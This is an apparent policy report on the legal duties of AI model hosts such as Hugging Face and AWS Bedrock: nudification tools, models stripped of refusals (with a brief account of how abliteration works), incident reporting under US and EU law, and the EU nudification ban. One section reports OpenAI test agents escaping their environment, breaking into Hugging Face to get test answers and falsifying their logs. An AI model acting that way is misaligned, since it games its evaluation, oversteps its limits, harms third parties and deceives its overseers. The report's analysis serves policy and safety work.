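The AI Forensics researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. According to the senator's letter, which cites a *WIRED* article, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible.

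Each Space runs code that its creator wrote, so requests and answers have no single format. One Space might take a typed instruction, another might take a sketch, and a third might send the work to another company's computers. A filter that works on the first could fail on the other two.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, responded with a prototype that tests the tools themselves and does not monitor visitors. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) The method has three steps:

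1. A program sends the Space a picture of a person and asks for a sexualized version.
2. Face-recognition software measures whether the person in the result still resembles the person in the original.
3. A classifier checks whether the result is sexual. If it is, and the face matches, the program flags the Space.

The face comparison is included because sexual images can be legitimate, for instance when they show an invented person. A tool that replaces the woman in the photograph with someone unrecognizable would not create an intimate image of her.

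To use a Space automatically, a program needs a predictable way to send it requests. Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos, normally provides one, and Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, or about 46, used it. They ran their system on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

The paper does not report error rates or the exact number of Spaces flagged, so it is unclear how much work the system would create for human reviewers. It also acknowledges that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. The classifier can miss images that sexualize someone who remains dressed, and the method does not cover tools that generate images of a celebrity from a name alone. A creator might also program a Space to recognize the test picture and refuse it, so Hugging Face would have to keep changing the pictures.

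The prototype never examines a live request, so it does not disprove the company's statement. Hugging Face could test popular image-editing Spaces and act on the results without reading anything that visitors submit, even if it is right that it can't install one filter on every Space. The difficulty of filtering everything does not explain why so many leading tools had no check.

Deciding what Hugging Face should do with a flagged Space is harder. If the nine-model test is a fair guide, removing every Space that can undress someone would remove most of the leading image editors, which people also use to restore old photographs or change a background. Hugging Face could take the less drastic step of requiring the creator to add an output check, such as SafetyChecker, and then repeat the test to see whether the check works. The check would also block some consensual images, though adults who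 want to make them can still download a model and run it privately.

### Models that no longer refuse

Abliterated models pose a different problem for Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a tool that removes a model's refusals.

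That is about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models then on the site. The count depends on tags, so it leaves out altered models that nobody labelled. It may also include several copies of the same model, or models that people use mainly to write fiction. It is therefore a poor measure of how many of the models would help an attacker.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, whose uploader had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed online, including another abliterated GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that one, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also stayed online, including some whose descriptions promoted them for offensive cybersecurity. The creators of one claimed to have tested it by generating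 working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

The company's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" fits a model trained on malware well, but it fits an abliterated model poorly because of how people make one.

Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal calculation could determine whether it refused a request. To stop a model from refusing, a program typically compares its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and alters the weights to suppress it. Any ability the altered model has to write a cyberattack was already there from the original developer's general-purpose training.

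The alteration also affects many subjects, so the same model may stop refusing a criminal who wants ransomware, a security tester who wants to attack their employer's network, and a novelist writing about a murder. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". On that view, the model is no more designed for crime than a search engine is.

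The counterargument is that a model's likely effect matters more than its maker's purpose. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once Anthropic had removed its safety restrictions. An attacker could remove the restrictions without help, but a copy with them already removed saves the effort and reaches people who wouldn't know how to do it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes roughly this point about the mass distribution of such models.

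Hugging Face could judge models by their titles and descriptions, which would explain the October removal. But this would mainly catch uploaders who advertise an offensive purpose, and they could delete the word "offensive" and post identical weights the next day. The word is also ambiguous, since "offensive security" is the normal term for authorized testing of a company's defences.

A test of what a model can do would be harder to evade. The company could ban altered models above some level of hacking ability and leave weaker ones alone. It would have to choose the level and test many models, and it would remove some that defenders use. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether repositories should allow abliterated models at all.

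Hugging Face appeared to have already decided that marketing a model for cyberattacks was enough to justify removing it, yet it left up some models with similar descriptions. The difficulty of defining "designed" in general does not excuse this inconsistency, because staff could have compared the descriptions without settling that question.

### Harm, and the comparison with managed catalogues

No one can calculate the number of victims from these counts, because one person may download a model and never open it while another uses it to make thousands of images. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Those reports also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming, and the totals do not show which models people used or where they got them.

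It is also uncertain how much harm better enforcement would prevent, because determined users can go elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues point to research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Pirated copies were still available, but some people gave up looking for them. This is encouraging, especially since many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may not be very persistent. But they may try harder than people looking for a pirated film, because there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate.

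The studies also do not show that managed catalogues do better. Stan (2026) writes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like the one AI Forensics used. However, those are the companies' own products, and the AI Forensics report did not test them. A catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock can screen requests and suspend customers, but outsiders cannot inspect its customers' applications the way they can read the code of a public Space.

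Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that its owner will prevent misuse either. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its image editor to sexualize pictures of people without their consent. They produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI controlled the model and could have blocked those requests. Researchers could compare repositories with catalogues fairly by sending the same pictures and requests to the image models on Bedrock, Foundry and Google's platform, and publishing how many complied.

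## Who must report an incident involving a hosted model?

Most laws on AI incidents require the model's developer to report them, but the developer often lacks the facts. When a customer misuses another company's model on Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS can see the requests its classifiers flag and knows which account sent them, while the developer may know nothing about the misuse. Hosts' own reporting duties mainly cover child sexual abuse and, in the European Union, suspected threats to a person's life or safety.

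California's AI incident law places no duty on hosts, but they can report incidents voluntarily. When Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive took the findings to federal officials.

### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law covers companies that offer the public electronic communication, storage or computer processing, which seems to include both repositories and cloud companies that run models. A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of the material. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully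 fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

The law does not require providers to search for CSAM. A host that scans images will therefore have more to report than one that does not, and a host that has blocked its own access to customers' text and images may never have anything to report.

AWS states that it "may" report apparent CSAM on Bedrock, but federal law gives it less discretion once it knows of the material. AWS also warns customers that they may have their own legal duties. A company that runs a public image generator on Bedrock could be a provider under that law, in which case both companies might have to report the same image.

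It is less clear whether a host must report a model file trained to produce such images, because the file is not itself an image. The law also does not require a host to tell the model's developer about a report, so the developer may not learn that people are getting past its safeguards.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

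New York sets a shorter deadline. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident occurred. The governor signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

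Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours. They go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most of the Illinois law to take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four situations:

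- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result
- a "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm
- loss of control of a model causes injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An incident counts as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted with no meaningful human oversight or evaded the control of its developer or user. A criminal who directed a model step by step through a cyberattack could therefore cause $2 billion in damage without the incident being reportable.

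These duties do not cover a host that only runs someone else's model. Google must report incidents involving Gemini, which it trained, but Anthropic must report those involving Claude, even when a customer uses Claude through Google. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, and a host could presumably report that way. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

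In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident, starting when it discovers the incident. If only the host has noticed the incident and does not tell the developer, the period may never begin.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how well reporting works. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary with anonymized totals starting in January 2027, and New York's office must do the same starting a year later. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

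### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

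A voluntary code for these developers, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns "undue delay" into numbers of days. A developer that signs it agrees to send a first report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

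The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs people gave the model and any safeguards that failed. If the model ran on Bedrock, AWS holds any record of those inputs. AWS normally keeps them for no more than 30 days, so they could be gone before the developer has to explain what happened. The code requires developers to report only "to the best of their knowledge", so a developer could comply while omitting the most useful part.

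The code requires developers to tell users, businesses that build on their models and other third parties how to report an incident to the developer. A host could use such a channel, but the code does not require it to.

Developers must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases. Those databases often depend on the press. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, for example, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage of the AI Forensics study. A developer can learn from such an entry about a problem that journalists have found, but not about a customer whom a host has quietly suspended.

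The other duty, in Article 73, concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) places this duty on the system's provider. The provider could be a customer who builds a recruitment tool on a hosted model, and in that case the host would normally have no duty to report. The law firm Freshfields notes that the system need not cause the harm directly. The provider may have to report an incident if the system's output led a person to make a harmful decision, as long as people were using the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.

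This second duty does not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed it in 2026. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, it will start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Threats to life under the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies when a hosting service learns of something that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely. The host must promptly inform the police or courts of the EU country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country that is, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is established or has its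 legal representative.

A suspicion is enough to require a report, but the duty covers only danger to people. For example, a host that discovers a customer stealing trade secrets would not have to report it under this article.

The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Hugging Face clearly does this with uploaded models. A managed catalogue does it when it stores a customer's fine-tuned model. It is less clear whether a catalogue is hosting when it only processes a prompt, or keeps the prompt for its own abuse monitoring. A cautious host would probably report a credible plan to kill someone without waiting for a court to settle the definition.

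### What hosts tell developers

Most laws address the developer, which would matter less if hosts routinely told developers about serious misuse. AWS's public documentation rules out sharing the prompts and outputs that AWS retains. It does not mention whether AWS tells developers how many requests it has flagged, how many customers it has suspended, or when it has found a serious attack. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service and customers responsible for those on their own side, and it gives developers no role.

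AWS may have promised developers more in private contracts. It checks for breaches of developers' usage rules as well as its own, so a developer has good reason to ask what those checks find. AWS could share a monthly count of suspensions for attempted hacking without revealing any customer's text, and the developer would at least know that people were misusing its model.

Microsoft may give developers contact details and usage figures, but these would not show that a customer had done anything wrong. Anthropic does its own reviewing for Claude in Foundry, so it does not depend on notices from Microsoft.

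### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the state reporting rules. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces.

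The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement and promised to contact any customers or partners it found were affected. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own machines.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly.

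California did not require a report. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only rule that could still have required a report was the one on models that deceive their developers.

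Arnold and Llerena argued in July that this rule might not apply either, partly because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later that summer, after Snow had spoken, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception easier to establish. But the state would also need to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. They object that officials often need an incident report to judge whether such conditions are met, while the law requires that judgment before anyone has to file one.

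Even a mandatory report might not have contained much. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI voluntarily published more than that, but it limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examining 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

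California's attorney general has since opened an investigation. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

Hugging Face was the victim in this incident. OpenAI was running its own models without a separate host, so it could investigate using its own records. If the attacker had been a customer renting a model from a cloud catalogue, the host would have held many of those records, and Hugging Face would not have known which host to ask.

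### A cyberattack through a managed catalogue

Suppose a criminal opens an account with a managed catalogue and uses another company's model to attack a group of French hospitals. The EU classes the model as having systemic risk, and the criminal directs it throughout. The hospitals lose access to their records for four days, cancel operations and spend $40 million on repairs, but nobody dies or is seriously injured. The host's classifiers flag the requests, an employee reads them, and the host closes the account. The developer cannot see the traffic, and nobody tells it about the attack.

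| Law | Who must report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US law on CSAM | No one | The attack involves no such material |
| California's SB 53 | No one | The harm is too small, and a person directed the model |
| New York and Illinois laws, once in effect | No one | They define an incident in the same way as California |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer, to the AI Office, once it learns of its model's role | The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
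| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No one | The duty has not started, and a criminal's hacking tool is unlikely to count as a high-risk system |
| Digital Services Act | The host, to the French authorities, if it counts as a hosting service | Cancelled operations put patients in danger |

If the target is instead a clothing retailer, the host no longer has any reason to suspect a threat to life, so the Digital Services Act does not apply. The developer would still have to report a serious breach to the AI Office, but it does not know about the breach, and none of these laws requires the host, which does know, to tell anybody. The retailer may have to report the theft of its customers' data under privacy law, though it probably cannot tell which model the attacker used.

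If the model had acted without supervision and caused more than $1 billion in property damage, SB 53 would require the developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Even then, the developer might discover it only through the news or a call from the host.

The marketplace the criminal used also affects whether the company that must report the incident has the evidence. If the criminal used Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would have the duty to report, but AWS would have the evidence. If the criminal used Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic would have both the duty and the evidence.

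## What does European and British law require of hosts?

The European Union (EU) has no law specifically for model hosts, but two general laws cover parts of their business. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to companies that store or spread other people's material. The AI Act applies mainly to organizations that develop AI systems or use them at work. Different features of one website can fall under different rules, and some of the questions that matter most to hosts are unsettled. Britain left the EU before the EU adopted either law, and relies on its own Online Safety Act and criminal offences.

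### The DSA's three tiers

The DSA's basic category is the hosting service, which stores material for its users. Under a procedure called notice and action, a hosting service must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal material, decide on each report, and tell the sender what it decided. If it removes or restricts access to material, it must give the uploader its reasons. It must also report suspected threats to life.

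An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' material available to the public at their request. It has all the duties of a hosting service and several more. Users can challenge its moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months, and can then take the dispute to an outside body. The platform must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organizations approved by national regulators. It must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal material. That duty could matter for Hugging Face, which did not ban the most active uploaders of deepfake models when Transformer reported them in 2025. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from most platform duties.

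A platform or search engine becomes "very large" when it reaches an average of 45 million users a month in the EU. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), these services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, undergo a yearly independent audit, and publish reports on their moderation twice a year. They must also give approved researchers access to internal data. Researchers studying a very large model repository could ask what staff had removed and how quickly. The European Commission supervises very large services directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

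### Where model hosts fit

| What the company offers | Likely tier | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Public model files on Hugging Face | Online platform | Fairly settled |
| Private model files on Hugging Face | Hosting service | Fairly settled |
| A Space's public page and code | Online platform | Fairly settled |
| Images that a Space makes for a visitor | Unclear | Argued |
| A customer's fine-tuned model in a managed catalogue | Hosting service | Fairly settled |
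| Models that the catalogue company chose to sell | Perhaps a hosting service | Argued |
| Requests passing through a router | Perhaps none of the three | Argued |

Hugging Face appears to accept that it is a platform. Its content policy recognizes uploaders' right to go to an out-of-court dispute body, and the DSA gives that right only to users of platforms. Huang's figure of 18 million users worldwide suggests that the site is well below the "very large" threshold. But the DSA also counts people who visit without an account, so the number of registered users is not enough to confirm this.

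A gated model can fall in either the hosting tier or the platform tier, depending on how users get access. The DSA's preamble treats material behind a registration step as public only if the site admits everyone automatically, rather than having a person decide whom to admit. Hugging Face grants access automatically by default, which would keep a model in the platform tier. A model is probably outside that tier if its author approves each request by hand.

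A Space is harder to classify because it does more than store information. The creator's code is clearly material that a user provided and Hugging Face published. But when a visitor submits a photograph, Hugging Face's computer runs the code and produces a new picture. The company could argue that it is still only hosting the creator's program, but a victim could answer that nobody had stored the picture until Hugging Face's computer made it.

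Managed catalogues are mostly outside the platform tier. Under the preamble, cloud storage and computing do not count as spreading information to the public merely because they support somebody else's website. An image-sharing app built on Amazon Bedrock could therefore be a platform while AWS is not.

AWS and Microsoft act more like shops when they select models for their catalogues, run them and charge for them, although they might claim to be storing the weights at the request of the developers who supply them. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its protection as a host if it played an active role that gave it knowledge of, or control over, what sellers posted. A company that tests and promotes a model has a weaker claim to be neutral than one that stores whatever users upload.

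### When does a host know that a model is illegal?

The DSA's safe harbour protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal material if the host does not know about it. Once the host finds out, it must act quickly to remove the material or disable access. The host also loses its protection against damages claims if it was aware of facts that made the illegality obvious. Losing the protection does not automatically make the host liable, because the victim must still show that the host broke another law, such as a privacy law.

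A user's report can give the host the necessary knowledge. It must identify the exact location of the material and explain why it is illegal, clearly enough that a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

This works reasonably well for photographs, because staff can look at them. It is less suited to a file of weights. Suppose a woman reports three items to a repository:

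- A model's page displays fake nude pictures of her. Staff can see the problem, so the host has to act on the pictures at least.
- A file called "Test model" reproduces her face when someone types a code word. Staff would have to run it to check, and the clothed portraits it also makes may be perfectly legal. Her report would be stronger if she attached sexual images that the model had produced.
- A Space undresses any woman in a photograph. It has nothing to do with her in particular, but since December 2, 2026 she can argue that the tool itself breaks the AI Act.

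The DSA's definition of illegal content is wide enough for all three arguments. It covers information that is illegal in itself or because of an activity it relates to, such as selling a banned product.

In a 2021 case involving YouTube, the Court of Justice held that a platform does not lose its protection from liability just because it knows generally that some users post illegal material. A newspaper report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of deepfake models would therefore not give the company knowledge of each model, but a list of links explaining why each one is allegedly illegal could.

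The DSA also bars EU governments from requiring a host to monitor everything it stores. A host that voluntarily looks for illegal material does not lose the safe harbour for doing so, but it must act on what it finds. If Hugging Face tested its image-editing Spaces with the prototype built by Bouchaud and Faddoul, each confirmed result would probably count as knowledge, so the law gives a cautious company some reason not to look.

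Hosts may face stricter duties under data protection law. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a classified-advertising site, owned by Russmedia, that had published a false advert presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the site was responsible for personal data in its adverts and could not use the hosting protection to avoid its data protection duties. It said the site should have identified adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent.

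A repository might have to do the same for models of real people. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2024 joint opinion that a model designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on is not anonymous. A LoRA that reproduces a named actress seems to fit that description. But the Russmedia case was about an advert that anyone could read, and a repository would argue that weights are different.

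### What ChatGPT's designation implies

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to meet the extra duties. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that the Commission did this because of ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT automatically searches the web when a question calls for it and returns an answer with links. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest this.

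The decision therefore does not make every company that runs a language model a search engine or a platform. For example, AWS does not become either by answering requests to Claude. If a host added its own public chat service with web search, the Commission could apply the same reasoning to that service.

Roblox, which the Commission designated as a very large online platform on the same day, is a closer parallel to Hugging Face. Its users build games with its software and publish them for others to play. Much of the games industry had assumed that, as an entertainment business, it fell outside the DSA. Hugging Face's users also build programs and publish them for others to run, so the company would have difficulty avoiding platform duties by calling itself a tool for developers. Olaizola Rosenblat advises companies to examine their services feature by feature, and a company with both a repository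 and a private computing service may well find that its duties differ between the two.

### When a host becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act gives most of its duties to providers. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A distributor is another member of the supply chain that makes an AI system available in the EU. The Act's amended text, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers wherever they are based.

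When a business uses Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic is the model's provider and AWS most resembles a distributor. The business is a deployer if it uses Claude internally, but it may be the provider of a new system if it sells a chatbot under its own brand.

The Act currently requires little of distributors. Their duties, such as checking that a system has the right documents, apply only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for those start in December 2027. The definition of a distributor also refers to AI systems, not models, so it's doubtful whether a repository of model files is one.

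A host can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a cloud company that sold a start-up's software for ranking job applicants under its own brand would take over the provider's duties. The law firm Paul Weiss warns that fine-tuning a general-purpose model for a high-risk use can have the same effect. In July 2026, the firm expected the Commission to publish separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

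The Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the indicative threshold as 10^23 calculations for a model that can generate language, images or audio. Under the Commission's guidelines as first published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

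If the original model took 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, the limit for a modification is 10^24. A home computer that performs 10^14 calculations a second would do about 9 × 10^16 in the 15 minutes it can take to make a model of a celebrity. The limit is about 11 million times higher. Most fine-tuning is far below the limit. Rounding the weights isn't training, so it doesn't seem to count either, even though it can change a model's answers.

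Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a general-purpose model to another company's site is the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore does not have to write technical documentation for general-purpose models that other developers upload. Mayer Brown notes that developers of open-source models are themselves exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

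### The ban on nudification systems

On December 2, 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act in the months after people misused Grok's image editor. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes that episode as a test of the laws the EU already had.

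*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, but it allows activities that national law permits, such as police work and some safety testing.

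For providers, the ban covers two kinds of system. The first is intended to make the prohibited material. The second includes general image generators, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions under which the ban applies to them. The prohibited result must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

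Under the regulation's preamble, the safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The European Union lists possible measures, including removing sexual images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and running a notice and action procedure. A provider doesn't necessarily need all of them.

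In the AI Forensics audit, seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman after one plain request. If a Space runs such a model and the same request keeps working, the outcome is reproducible and, by now, hard to call unforeseeable. A Space with no checks around the model would probably fail the test. One with a basic output filter might pass, depending on how often the filter works and what similar services use.

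Open models are harder to judge because users can remove safeguards. A filter that a user can switch off by editing one line of code offers little protection, and under the preamble, providers should expect people to get around safeguards when doing so takes no significant technical work. Filtering the training data is harder to undo because someone would have to train the model again. The European Union also accepts that a provider's options for dealing with reported misuse depend on how it released the system, such as through an open-source release.

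The ban leaves out some images that victims may find just as distressing. It does not cover a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini if her intimate parts are hidden and she is not engaged in sexually explicit activity. It also excludes cartoons, as well as edits to an existing intimate image that reveal nothing more, such as changing the background.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower, according to Jarovsky, so a start-up with €20 million in turnover would face at most €1.4 million. The limit for Hugging Face could rise sharply if regulators treated it as part of Nvidia after the purchase. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, and 7% of that is about $15 billion, more than Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face.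 A fine near that size is very unlikely, but Nvidia's lawyers would have a reason to look closely at Spaces.

### Does hosting a Space or a model file break the ban?

The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for one's own use.

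A Space is a complete system, with a model, code and a page where visitors can use it. Its creator is the most natural candidate for provider. A company that publishes a free Space to advertise its software would find it hard to argue that this is not commercial, while a student who publishes one as a hobby has a stronger case.

Hugging Face's own position is less clear. It supplies the computer and the web page, decides how to rank Spaces, and can stop any of them. The preamble sets higher expectations for providers that keep "effective control" of a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". But Hugging Face does not easily meet the definition of a provider, because it usually has not developed the Space or put its name on it. The ban also refers to placing a system on the market, not to making it available afterwards, which is what a distributor does. On the present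 wording, the ban seems to fit the creator better than Hugging Face, unless Hugging Face offers the tool as its own product.

The case against hosts is even weaker for a model file, because the ban covers AI systems. According to the original AI Act's preamble, a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights site, argues that the ban may cover someone who modifies a general-purpose model and offers a finished system for making the banned material. He doubts that it covers distributing the weights alone in the same way. Hosts cannot rely on the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software, because it does not apply to prohibited systems.

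A host that is not a provider still has to consider the DSA. A Space that breaks the ban is probably illegal content, and a precise report would give Hugging Face knowledge of it. The company would then have to remove the Space quickly or risk losing the safe harbour. This may be the ban's main effect on repositories, since a victim or trusted flagger would no longer need to show that the tool had produced a particular illegal picture.

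The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban took effect, and anyone can comment on them until January 8, 2027. They may clarify who is responsible for a Space. Such guidelines are not binding, as the Commission says of its earlier ones on prohibited AI practices, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Hugging Face and the first days of the ban

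*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on July 30 that the Commission was examining AI Forensics' findings about Hugging Face and had pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. This was not an announcement of a formal investigation. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal material online, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

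When the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they did to stop users from downloading illegal apps. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main way people reach these tools. Hugging Face was not on the list. One likely reason is that the Commission supervises very large services itself and leaves most supervision of smaller ones to national regulators. The omission therefore does not mean that the Commission was satisfied with Hugging Face.

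National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office is responsible for systems built into very large platforms and search engines, and for those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would usually handle a Space built by one person on another company's model. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

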